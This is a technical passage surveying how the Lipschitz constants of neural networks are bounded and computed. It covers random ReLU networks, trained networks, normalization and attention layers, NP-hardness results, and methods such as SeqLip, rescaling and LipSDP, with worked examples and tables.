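For networks with random weights, theory can replace the search. He initialization, a standard way to choose a ReLU network's starting weights, draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. According to a theorem from random matrix theory that *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* uses, an $N\times n$ matrix of independent standard normal numbers has an expected spectral norm of at most $\sqrt N+\sqrt n$. For large matrices this is also close to the actual value. A wide square layer under He initialization therefore has spectral norm

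$$\sqrt{2/n}\cdot2\sqrt n=2\sqrt2\approx2.83,$$

and ten such layers have a product of $2.83^{10}\approx32{,}768$.

A typical vector does not grow as it passes through a layer. The matrix doubles its squared length on average, and ReLU halves it again by setting about half of the coordinates to zero. He initialization uses the variance $2/n$ so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. The product of spectral norms, however, includes a factor of 2.83 for every layer, as if each layer received the vector that it stretches the most.

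This comparison does not prove that the product is loose, because the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst input, not a typical one. Geuchen and colleagues proved that it is loose for random networks with one hidden layer. They use a slightly different scaling, with variance $2/N$ in a hidden layer of width $N$ and variance 1 in the output layer. With $d$ inputs and one output, the true constant is then of order $\sqrt d$ with high probability, for any width and any biases. The product of the two layer norms is about $\sqrt2\,(\sqrt N+\sqrt d)$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases. With 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the product is about 156, while $\sqrt d$ is 10. The true constant is much smaller because the gradient at any input is a sum of thousands of weight vectors with random signs, which mostly cancel.

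For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt d$ if the network is wide enough. But their upper bound on its expected value contains the factor $(2\sqrt2)^L$ for $L$ hidden layers, so it grows exponentially with depth, at the same rate as the product of spectral norms. Their results left open whether the constant of a deep random network also grows exponentially.

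It does not. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that for wide networks without biases,

$$L(f)\asymp\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)},$$

where $L$ on the right is again the number of hidden layers and $\asymp$ means that the two sides differ by at most a fixed constant factor. To convert to standard He initialization one divides by $\sqrt d$, which leaves $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this from 1 to 1.8, and a hundred layers raise it to 2.4.

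The gradient at a fixed input has norm of order $\sqrt d$, which gives most of the lower bound. It is harder to show that no other input has a much larger gradient. Dirksen and colleagues do this by bounding how much the gradient can differ between two nearby inputs, which depends on how many units switch on or off between them. They also prove that the slow logarithmic growth is real and not an artifact of the proof.

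They have a separate result for the hidden layers without the output layer. In a wide enough network, the Lipschitz constant of this part stays below a fixed number at any depth. Under their scaling, the first matrix has norm close to $\sqrt2$ when there are far more units than inputs, and each later one has norm $2\sqrt2$. The second column below lists the product of these norms. The third column shows how much the product of the hidden matrices, without activations, stretches a typical vector.

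| Hidden layers | Product of norms | Stretch without activations | $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 91 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 16,384 | 32 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 540 million | 1,024 | 2.0 |

The third column grows as $2^{L/2}$ while the true constant of the hidden layers stays bounded. So the norm of the multiplied-out weights exceeds the true constant in ordinary random networks, not only in hand-built examples such as the dead unit. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* uses this norm to conclude that the Lipschitz constant of random networks grows exponentially with depth when the weights are large enough. Dirksen and colleagues' result contradicts this for wide ReLU networks under He initialization.

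The third column also implies a limit on every method that uses only the weights. The formal global Lipschitz constant is never below the norm of the multiplied-out weights, so it grows at least as fast as $2^{L/2}$. The error of any weight-only bound for these networks must therefore grow exponentially with depth, even if the bound is far tighter than the product.

The theorem requires the width $N$ to exceed a constant times $d\,L^6\ln(eL)$, which for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and ten hidden layers is about 2.6 billion, before multiplying by the unspecified constant. The upper bound alone requires about 86 million by the same calculation, which is still wider than any real layer. The result may hold at smaller widths than the proof requires, but for networks of practical size the theorem is only a guide.

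Biases make the result slightly weaker. Adding them can never bring the constant below that of the same network without biases, because biases become negligible at inputs far from the origin, so the lower bound still holds. For common bias distributions such as the normal, Dirksen and colleagues proved an upper bound of order $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt L+\sqrt{\ln N})$, so the constant grows at most as the square root of the depth. They also mention other researchers' recent bound for smooth activations, which still grows exponentially with depth.

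### Trained networks small enough to search

Training could in principle align the layers and bring the true constant closer to the product. Scaman and Virmaux tested this with networks of four to ten layers on two problems. In the first, networks with 20 ReLU units per layer fit a random smooth function from 15,000 points. The function had only two variables, so grid search could find the true constant almost exactly. In the second, convolutional networks classified MNIST digits. Grid search was infeasible there, so they used annealing instead.

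| Layers | 2-D: product | 2-D: grid search | Ratio | MNIST: product | MNIST: annealing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.10 | 19 | 790 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 | 12,141 | 43.6 | 278 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 4.5 million | 107.8 | 42,000 |

On the two-dimensional problem, each added layer multiplied the product by about 2.9 on average and the true constant by about 1.2. This would be expected if the bound loses a roughly constant factor at every activation layer. The target function was equally complicated at every depth, so fitting it did not require the deeper networks to be much steeper.

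The MNIST ratios are less certain. Scaman and Virmaux warn that the annealing values are probably too low, since annealing also underestimated the Lipschitz constant on the two-dimensional data. If it underestimated the constant of the ten-layer MNIST network by a factor of three, as it did for the ten-layer network on the two-dimensional data, the product would still be about 14,000 times too large. But annealing may not work as well with 784 inputs as with two.

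Some earlier work multiplied the layers' Frobenius norms instead. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is easier to compute than the spectral norm and never smaller. For the ten-layer network on two-dimensional data, the product of Frobenius norms was 7.3 million, nearly 400 times the product of spectral norms.

Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 36.2 million for AlexNet. This is 46 times the figure from Szegedy and colleagues' norms because they used a different set of trained weights. They thought this product was probably far above the true constant, but had no lower estimate for AlexNet and left the question open.

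Kuang and colleagues cite published overestimates that range from a factor of about 100 to more than $10^{20}$. Much of this range is due to network depth, so an overestimate factor means little without the architecture and training method.

### How the gap changes with training, size and data

Khromov and Singh tracked the product and the sampled lower estimate through training. In their smallest experiments, they trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 sequences of 40 numbers. With 256 hidden units, the lower estimate grew 63-fold from initialization to the end of training and the product grew 66-fold, so their ratio barely changed. With 65,536 units, the lower estimate grew 40-fold but the product grew only 10-fold, so the ratio shrank by a factor of four. The theory of random networks suggests that this happens because a very wide layer starts with a product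 far above the true constant, and training then adds structure that the random weights lacked.

Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. Training instead widened the gap between the product and the lower estimate, which reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was about $10^{27}$ at initialization. Late in training, it grew roughly as the seventh power of the number of epochs (passes through the training data), while the lower estimate grew roughly as the square root. At these fitted rates, the product grew by a factor of about 19 over the last 30 of the 90 epochs, while the lower estimate rose by only 22%.

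They computed the lower estimate on 200,000 images, because a single evaluation on all 1.2 million would have taken almost as much computation as training the network. To measure the effect of sampling, they processed the full set with the smaller ResNet18 and found that samples of 200,000 images underestimated the maximum by about 11% on average. They then took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged these images in pairs, which raised the norms by less than a factor of two.

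These checks make it unlikely that the network is close to as steep as the product allows on images that resemble photographs. They cannot rule out a steep region elsewhere, so 40 orders of magnitude is only an upper limit on how much the product overestimates the global Lipschitz constant, and the actual overestimate is unknown.

Depth widened the gap in small networks too. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units and fitted power laws to the results for two or more layers. After training, the product grew as depth to the power 3.3 and the lower estimate as depth to the power 2.0, so doubling the depth multiplied their ratio by about 2.5. Before training, the lower estimate fell steeply with depth while the product rose slightly, and doubling the depth multiplied the ratio by about seven.

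Width has a less regular effect, which Khromov and Singh relate to double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on test data often falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. The lower estimates for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 have such a peak:

| Channels in the first layer | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
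| Largest sampled Jacobian norm | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

The usual explanation is that a network with barely enough parameters has to bend sharply to pass through every training point, while a larger one can fit the same points smoothly. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, the product, the lower estimate and the test loss all peaked near this threshold and then declined. So the product can follow a real trend in the function even when its value is far too large. But in fully connected networks on MNIST1D, both the product and the test loss rose again at the largest widths. Khromov and Singh suggest that this could be a third phase that other researchers have described, but they did not test the idea.

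For label noise, Khromov and Singh report only the lower estimate. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. At a given width, the estimate first rose as more labels became wrong, because the network had to separate similar images with different labels. Beyond some noise level, it fell. They explain the fall with an extreme case in which the labels are pure noise and the network is too small to memorize them. The best it can do then is give the same output for every input, which makes its Lipschitz constant 0. Larger networks could memorize more noise before the estimate fell, and the largest fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller ones did.

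Increasing the MNIST1D training set from 100 to 4,000 examples raised the product sevenfold and the lower estimate fourfold, according to the fitted trends.

The product and the lower estimate can also change separately. When Khromov and Singh added the lower estimate to the training loss as a penalty, recomputing it every epoch, the test loss improved but the product hardly changed.

### Residual blocks and other branches

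Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm extends the rule of multiplying the layers' norms to networks with branches, and to any other computation built from simple operations. It computes a bound for each operation in order. For each of the operation's inputs, it multiplies the operation's greatest sensitivity to that input by the bound already computed for that input, then adds the results. For a plain chain of layers, this gives the product of the layers' norms.

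For a residual block $x+\phi(x)$, the rule gives $1+L(\phi)$. This is exact if $\phi(x)=x$, since the block then doubles its input. If $\phi(x)=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the block returns $x$ for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so its true constant is 1, but the rule still gives 2 because adding the two bounds ignores any cancellation between the branch and the shortcut. If a network instead concatenates the outputs of two branches with constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, Luo and colleagues show that the combined constant is at most $\sqrt{L_1^2+L_2^2}$.

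The factors from each block multiply, so the sixteen residual blocks in ResNet50 give a bound of $2^{16}=65{,}536$ even if every branch has constant 1. If we ignore the first and last layers and treat every shortcut as the identity, each block must contribute a factor of about 49 to reach the $10^{27}$ that Khromov and Singh found at initialization. Each branch contains three convolutions, each followed by a normalization layer, so a factor of 3.6 for each of these pairs is enough.

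### Normalization layers

Batch normalization, the kind in ResNet50, rescales each feature by its mean and variance over a batch of examples. Once training is over, the network uses stored values of these statistics, and the layer becomes a fixed linear map that multiplies feature $i$ by

$$s_i=\frac{\gamma_i}{\sqrt{v_i+\varepsilon}},$$

where $v_i$ is the stored variance, $\gamma_i$ is a learned scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Its spectral norm is the largest $|s_i|$, which is the value Khromov and Singh use. A feature that hardly varied in the training data can therefore make the bound very large on its own. During training the rule does not apply in this form, because the output for one example also depends on the others in the batch.

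Treating batch normalization as a separate layer also loosens the bound. Suppose a layer multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and batch normalization then multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they return the input unchanged, but the product of their norms is 100. Such a case is plausible because batch normalization shrinks features with large variance and enlarges those with small variance. In a trained network, both maps are linear, so one can multiply them into a single matrix before taking the norm. This gives a valid bound that is never larger than the product of the separate norms.

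Layer normalization, the usual choice in transformers, computes the mean and variance from the coordinates of the current input, so it is not linear. It is steepest where the variance is close to zero. With unit scales, its Lipschitz constant is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about 316 for the common setting $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. A typical input has a variance far above $\varepsilon$, so a bound that multiplies by 316 for each such layer is extremely loose.

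### Dot-product attention

Self-attention processes a sequence of vectors, one for each word or image patch. Each output is a weighted average of these vectors, with weights computed by applying softmax to dot products between them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. This is because attention multiplies the input by weights that also depend on the input, much as $t^2$ multiplies $t$ by $t$. Softmax alone has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, according to Luo and colleagues.

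Their proof is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number. The output at position $i$ is then

$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_ix_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_ix_k}},$$

where $a$ is a learned constant. If $x_i=0$, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. The derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ at this point is $1/N$ plus $a$ times the variance of the $N$ numbers in the sequence, and this variance can be as large as we like.

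For the sequence $(0,r,-r)$ with $a=1$, the derivative is $(1+2r^2)/3$, which is 1 for $r=1$, 67 for $r=10$ and 6,667 for $r=100$. At $r=100$, moving the first number from 0 to 0.05 puts almost all the weight on the number 100, and the output jumps from 0 to about 99. Kim and colleagues suggest that this could make training unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

For this reason, Khromov and Singh could report only the lower estimate for vision transformers.

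A finite constant exists if the inputs stay within a bounded region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) uses such a bound, by Castin and colleagues, for single-head attention on inputs in a ball of fixed radius. It argues that the restriction matters little because real inputs are always bounded. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) compares several such local bounds, one of which improves on another by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ for a sequence of length $n$. It notes that the bounds grow with the sequence length and the size of the inputs. The example above shows that any valid bound must grow with input size, at least as fast as $r^2$.

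Many transformers apply layer normalization just before attention, which keeps the inputs bounded. With unit scales and no shift, a normalized vector with $D$ coordinates has length at most $\sqrt D$. The attention layer's Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius $\sqrt D$ is finite, so using it makes the product finite. But the product also includes a factor of up to 316 from each normalization layer, so it may still be too large to be useful.

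Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention layer and proved that the new version, L2 attention, has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It replaces the dot products with negative squared distances and uses the same matrix for queries and keys, the two sets of vectors it compares. Their Euclidean bound on the constant grows with the sequence length $N$ roughly as $\sqrt N\log N$. For 1,000 positions and attention heads of dimension 64, the bound for each attention layer multiplies the norms of the weight matrices by about 74.

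## Why the exact constant is hard to compute, and cheap improvements on the product

One way to compute a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is to list its linear pieces and take the largest Jacobian norm. This works only for small problems. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off across a hyperplane, so 100 units divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 pieces. With five inputs the maximum is about 79 million, and with 100 or more inputs it is $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$.

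Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's Lipschitz constant is at most a given number, even with one hidden layer. So no algorithm can compute the constant in polynomial time unless P = NP.

### The reduction from quadratic maximization

Their proof starts from the problem of maximizing $\sigma^\top H\sigma$ over the cube $0\le\sigma_k\le1$, where $H$ is a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. This problem was already known to be NP-hard. They turn any instance of it into a network whose Lipschitz constant gives the answer.

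Write $H=W_1W_1^\top$ and use $W_1$ as the first weight matrix. Call its rows $g_1,\dots,g_n$, so that unit $k$ receives $g_k^\top x$. Set all biases to 0 and all output weights to 1, which gives

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^n\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k^\top x).$$

If $\sigma_k$ is 1 when unit $k$ is on and 0 otherwise, the gradient is $\sum_k\sigma_kg_k$ and its squared length is $\sigma^\top H\sigma$. Because $H$ has full rank, the numbers $g_k^\top x$ can take any combination of signs, so every activation pattern occurs at some input. The quadratic is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner, where every $\sigma_k$ is 0 or 1. This maximum is the square of the network's Lipschitz constant, so a fast way to compute the constant would also solve the quadratic problem.

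Geometrically, the task is to choose the subset of the vectors $g_1,\dots,g_n$ with the longest sum. For example, if $g_1=(3,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,1)$, their sum is $(1,1)$, with length 1.41, but $g_1$ alone has length 3, so the Lipschitz constant is 3. Trying every subset is easy with two vectors but impractical with hundreds, and if the vectors partly cancel, we can't decide on each one separately, because whether to include it depends on which others are in the sum. If no two vectors had a negative inner product, the problem would be easy, because the longest sum would include them all.

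Every activation pattern occurs in these networks, so the true constant equals the formal global Lipschitz constant. Computing the formal constant exactly is therefore also NP-hard.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the theorem from Euclidean distance to all $\ell_p$ distances. They also found that linear programming can compute the constant in polynomial time for networks of any depth that have one output and no negative weights after the first layer, if input distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. For Euclidean distance, the problem is NP-hard even for these networks, because the network in Scaman and Virmaux's proof is one of them.

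### Approximation is hard too

Jordan and Dimakis proved that even a rough approximation of the Lipschitz constant can be infeasible to compute. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one output, with input distance measured by either the largest coordinate change ($\ell_\infty$) or the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$). It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3SAT cannot be solved in subexponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $N^{1-c}$ of the true constant, for any $c>0$, where $N$ is the size of the network's description. The worst-case error factor of any polynomial-time algorithm therefore grows at least almost in proportion to $N$.

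The proof encodes the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two linked. The network has one input for each node, and its first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1. The second hidden layer has one unit for each node, which turns on only if that node's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all linked nodes are close to −1. The units of two linked nodes therefore can't be on together, so the active units always form an independent set. Jordan and Dimakis scale the output weights so that each active unit adds at most 1 to the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and they show that some input reaches this maximum for all active units at once. For $\ell_\infty$ distance, the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of this sum, so it equals the size of the largest independent set. They prove the $\ell_1$ case with a similar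 network that has one extra input.

Froese and colleagues show that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a network with two hidden layers within any factor is NP-hard for every $\ell_p$ distance, including Euclidean distance. Their construction starts from a graph whose nodes are divided into $k$ groups, and the problem is to decide whether we can choose one node from each group so that every two chosen nodes are linked.

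The network has $k$ inputs, one for the choice in each group. Every node has its own number, and for each group a function of that group's input spikes to 1 at the numbers of its nodes. For each pair of groups, another function spikes to 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum of a linked pair's numbers. The numbers are chosen so that no two of these sums coincide. There are $T=k+k(k-1)/2$ functions in total. If a suitable choice of nodes exists, they all equal 1 at the corresponding input. If none exists, every input makes at least one of them zero. Their total minus $T-1$ therefore reaches 1 in the first case and never exceeds 0 in the second. After a final ReLU, the output is constantly zero when no suitable choice exists, so the Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the constant is positive. Any algorithm that approximates the Lipschitz constant within a guaranteed factor, however large,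 would have to tell these cases apart.

The same construction shows that, under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so listing the linear pieces is close to the best possible method. If the depth is unlimited, approximating the constant is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, because the early layers can recover the $k$ choices from the digits of that input.

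Unless P = NP, any upper bound computable in polynomial time must therefore exceed the exact constant by an arbitrarily large factor for some networks. These networks encode hard graph problems, but the theorems do not rule out tight bounds for networks trained on ordinary data. The argument also does not apply to the formal constant, which allows the final ReLU to be active even if no input activates it.

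### SeqLip: one gate problem for each activation layer

Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip, which is the product bound for a plain chain of layers, is exact for some functions. For $\ln(1+e^{x/2})+|x/2-\omega\sin x|$ with $\omega>0$, it adds the slope bounds of the two terms, $1/2$ and $1/2+\omega$, to get $1+\omega$. This is the true Lipschitz constant because, at large $x$, both terms come arbitrarily close to their steepest slopes at the same points. In a deep network the steepest slopes usually do not coincide, so Scaman and Virmaux developed SeqLip to account for part of the misalignment.

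The formal constant requires a search over all gates at once. For ten layers with 20 units in each hidden layer, that means $2^{180}$ patterns. SeqLip divides this into nine searches of $2^{20}$ patterns each, about 9 million in total. To do this, it writes each weight matrix as $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$, its singular value decomposition, where $U_k$ and $V_k$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma_k$ contains the singular values. Each inner $\Sigma_k$ is then split into two factors $\Sigma_k^{1/2}$, one for the activation layer before it and one for the activation layer after it. The bound is

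$$L_{\text{SeqLip}}=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\;\max_{\sigma_k\in[0,1]^{n_k}}\left\|\tilde\Sigma_{k+1}V_{k+1}^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_k)\,U_k\tilde\Sigma_k\right\|_2,$$

where $\tilde\Sigma_k=\Sigma_k$ for the first and last matrices and $\Sigma_k^{1/2}$ for the others.

The SeqLip bound is valid because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms. It is never larger than the product bound, since each gate matrix has norm at most 1 and the square roots multiply back to the full spectral norms. With one hidden layer there is nothing to split, so SeqLip equals the formal constant. For the ten-unit network with alternating output weights, both equal 5, half of the product bound.

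This also means SeqLip is NP-hard to compute exactly. Scaman and Virmaux try every gate pattern for layers of up to about 20 units. For wider layers they use a greedy version that improves the gates by gradient ascent. The table shows their results for the networks trained on two-dimensional data, the MNIST networks and AlexNet.

| Network | Product | SeqLip | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
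| 2-D data, 4 layers | 33.0 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 2-D data, 5 layers | 134 | 72.9 | 1.8 |
| 2-D data, 7 layers | 295 | 130 | 2.3 |
| 2-D data, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 7.8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 86 (greedy) | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 (greedy) | 5.4 |
| AlexNet | 36.2 million | 5.45 million (greedy) | 6.6 |

SeqLip's gains grow with depth but are far below the factor of $\pi$ per activation layer that independent random singular directions would give in the best case. For the ten-layer network on two-dimensional data, that would be a factor of about 30,000, but the actual gain was 7.8, or about 1.26 per activation layer. The SeqLip bound is still 144 times the true constant found by grid search.

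A more basic problem with the greedy results is that they may not be upper bounds. Each factor in SeqLip is a maximum, and gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum below the global one. On the two-dimensional data, the error was tiny. For ten layers, the greedy method gave 2,463.36 and exhaustive search gave 2,463.44. But those layers had only 20 units, and an exhaustive check is infeasible for AlexNet.

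For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. They computed these by power iteration without writing out the huge matrix of a convolution. Automatic differentiation can carry out each step because the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wx\|^2$ is $W^\top Wx$. Discarding the remaining singular values can only lower the norms, so this error is in the same direction as the first. They therefore call 5.45 million an "upper bound approximation". It is a reasonable estimate of SeqLip, but it cannot be used to certify robustness.

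### Averaging over groups of layers

Combettes and Pesquet's bound needs no search over gates. For three weight matrices, the average described earlier becomes

$$\theta=\tfrac14\big(\|W_3W_2W_1\|_2+\|W_3W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2+\|W_3\|_2\|W_2W_1\|_2+\|W_3\|_2\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2\big).$$

Each term corresponds to one way of cutting the chain of matrices into groups.

Combettes and Pesquet tested this on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. On average, $\theta$ was 0.67 times the product, and at best 0.51 times. The formal constant, which they could compute for such small networks, averaged 0.45 times the product. The averaged bound therefore closed more than half the gap between the product and the formal constant.

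The number of terms doubles with each hidden layer, so computing them one by one takes time exponential in the depth. With 50 weight matrices there would be more than 500 trillion terms. However, the terms share most of their factors, and a recursion avoids the exponential cost. Set $S_0=1$ and

$$S_k=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\|W_kW_{k-1}\cdots W_{j+1}\|_2\,S_j.$$

Then $\theta=S_K/2^{K-1}$. For $K=3$ this gives exactly the four terms above. Only $K(K+1)/2$ different norms appear, which is 1,275 for 50 matrices.

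The method improves on the product of norms by at most a factor of 2 per hidden layer, because the full product enters the average with weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers. For the ten-layer network on two-dimensional data, even the largest possible improvement would leave a bound of $19{,}248/512\approx37.6$, more than twice the true constant.

Pintore and Després propose another easily computed bound for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances. They replace every weight with its absolute value, multiply the matrices together and take the norm of the result. For these distances, the bound is never larger than the product of the layers' norms. For Euclidean distance it can be larger, because taking absolute values can increase a spectral norm. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$ has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, but the matrix of its absolute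 values has spectral norm 2.

### Rescaling the hidden units

Since the product bound depends on how the hidden units are scaled, Kuang and colleagues search for the scaling that makes it smallest:

$$\inf_{\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_{K-1}}\|W_K\Lambda_{K-1}\|_2\,\|\Lambda_{K-1}^{-1}W_{K-1}\Lambda_{K-2}\|_2\cdots\|\Lambda_1^{-1}W_1\|_2,$$

where each $\Lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Every choice of these matrices gives a valid upper bound, so an optimizer that stops early returns a looser bound but never a false one. Greedy SeqLip lacks this safety because it approximates a maximum from below.

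They tested the method on the three-layer MNIST network from earlier, which they had trained until it reached at least 97% test accuracy. The search has only 200 variables, one per hidden unit. Starting from the original scaling, a standard quasi-Newton optimizer produced the following result. ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP that solves one semidefinite program per layer, serves as a comparison.

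| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | – |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling lowered the bound by 4.84 and ECLipsE lowered it by 8.90, so rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues report that the remaining gap almost disappears in other cases, such as when an adaptive optimizer trains the network. The timings depend on the solvers, and we cannot infer from a test on one shallow network how much rescaling would help a deep network whose product is thousands of times too large.

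Rescaling cannot bring the ten-unit network's bound below 10, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument given earlier. SeqLip gives a bound of 5 because it uses the fact that ReLU's slope is never negative.

### The three methods on small examples

The best method depends on where the slack comes from. A few networks small enough to calculate by hand illustrate this. The "diagonal pair" is the earlier example with weight matrices $\mathrm{diag}(3,0.5)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,3)$. The next row inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity, which leaves the function unchanged.

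| Network | True constant | Product | SeqLip | Averaged bound | Rescaled product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units, alternating signs | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The same, with one unit rescaled by 100 | 1 | 300 | 5 | 150 | 10 |
| Diagonal pair | 1.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 1.5 |
| Diagonal pair with identity layer between | 1.5 | 9 | 9 | 7.13 | 1.5 |
| Dead unit | 0 | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |

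SeqLip removes slack between neighbouring layers, whether it comes from misaligned directions or from gates that cannot reverse a sign, but it doesn't remove slack that involves layers further apart. The identity matrix in the middle stretches every direction equally, so it aligns perfectly with the layer on either side, and SeqLip gives 9 even though the outer layers undo each other. One term of the averaged bound multiplies all three matrices together, but its weight is only a quarter.

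Rescaling gives the exact constant for both diagonal networks because it can balance the two coordinates across any number of layers. It also lowers the bound for the badly scaled ten-unit network to 10, the lowest value rescaling can reach. The averaged bound stays at 150 for that network because the inflated product makes up half of the average.

We can combine the methods by finding the best scaling first and then applying SeqLip to the rescaled matrices, since rescaling a ReLU network leaves its function unchanged. The resulting bound is 5 for both ten-unit networks and 1.5 for both diagonal ones. The bound for the network with the dead unit stays at a million, because none of these methods takes into account which activation patterns an input can produce.

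## Upper bounds from semidefinite programming

SeqLip uses the limited slope of ReLU, but only for one activation layer at a time. Rescaling works across layers but ignores this limit. LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, uses the limit in all layers at once. It is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem that requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can find the global optimum to any desired precision in polynomial time.

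### LipSDP for one hidden layer

Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between any two inputs to a network $f(x)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$. Let $\Delta y=W_1\Delta x$ be the resulting difference in the hidden units' pre-activations, and $\Delta z$ the difference in their activations. The network's output then changes by $W_2\Delta z$. The biases cancel, as they do in the product bound.

For ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, a line through any two points of the activation's graph has a slope between 0 and 1. So each $\Delta z_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta y_i$, which we can write as a single quadratic inequality:

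$$\Delta z_i\,(\Delta y_i-\Delta z_i)\ge0.$$

Now give each unit a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$, multiply its inequality by $\lambda_i$ and add them all up. With $T$ for the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, this gives

$$\Delta z^\top T\,(W_1\Delta x-\Delta z)\ge0.$$

We want a number $\rho$ for which $\|W_2\Delta z\|^2\le\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$, because $\sqrt\rho$ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose we find $\rho$ and multipliers such that

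$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_2\Delta z\|^2\;\ge\;2\,\Delta z^\top T\,(W_1\Delta x-\Delta z)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, including combinations that no pair of inputs produces. For combinations that do come from a pair of inputs, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the left-hand side is too, and this is the inequality we wanted.

Both sides are quadratic in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, so the condition holds for all vectors exactly when the matrix

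$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-W_1^\top T\\-TW_1&2T-W_2^\top W_2\end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalues. Its entries are linear in $\rho$ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest possible $\rho$ is a semidefinite program.

If we knew only that the slopes lie between −1 and 1, the inequality for each unit would be $\Delta y_i^2-\Delta z_i^2\ge0$. The same steps would then give the smallest product of norms achievable by rescaling the hidden units. With one hidden layer, LipSDP therefore improves on the rescaled product only by ruling out negative slopes.

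### The ten-unit network by hand

In the network with ten hidden units and alternating output weights, $W_1$ is a column of ones and $W_2$ is a row of alternating 1 and −1. Set every multiplier to the same value $t$. Let $p$ be the component of $\Delta z$ in the direction of the all-ones vector, $q$ its component in the direction of the alternating vector, and $r$ the length of the rest. The two directions are perpendicular and both vectors have length $\sqrt{10}$, so the condition becomes

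$$\rho\,\Delta x^2-2\sqrt{10}\,t\,p\,\Delta x+2t\,p^2+(2t-10)\,q^2+2t\,r^2\ge0.$$

The term in $q$ requires $t\ge5$. The first three terms are nonnegative for every $\Delta x$ and $p$ when $10t^2\le2t\rho$, which means $\rho\ge5t$. The smallest $\rho$ is therefore 25, at $t=5$, and the bound is $\sqrt{25}=5$, half the product bound of 10. Unequal multipliers cannot lower the LipSDP bound further, because it is never below the formal global Lipschitz constant, which is also 5.

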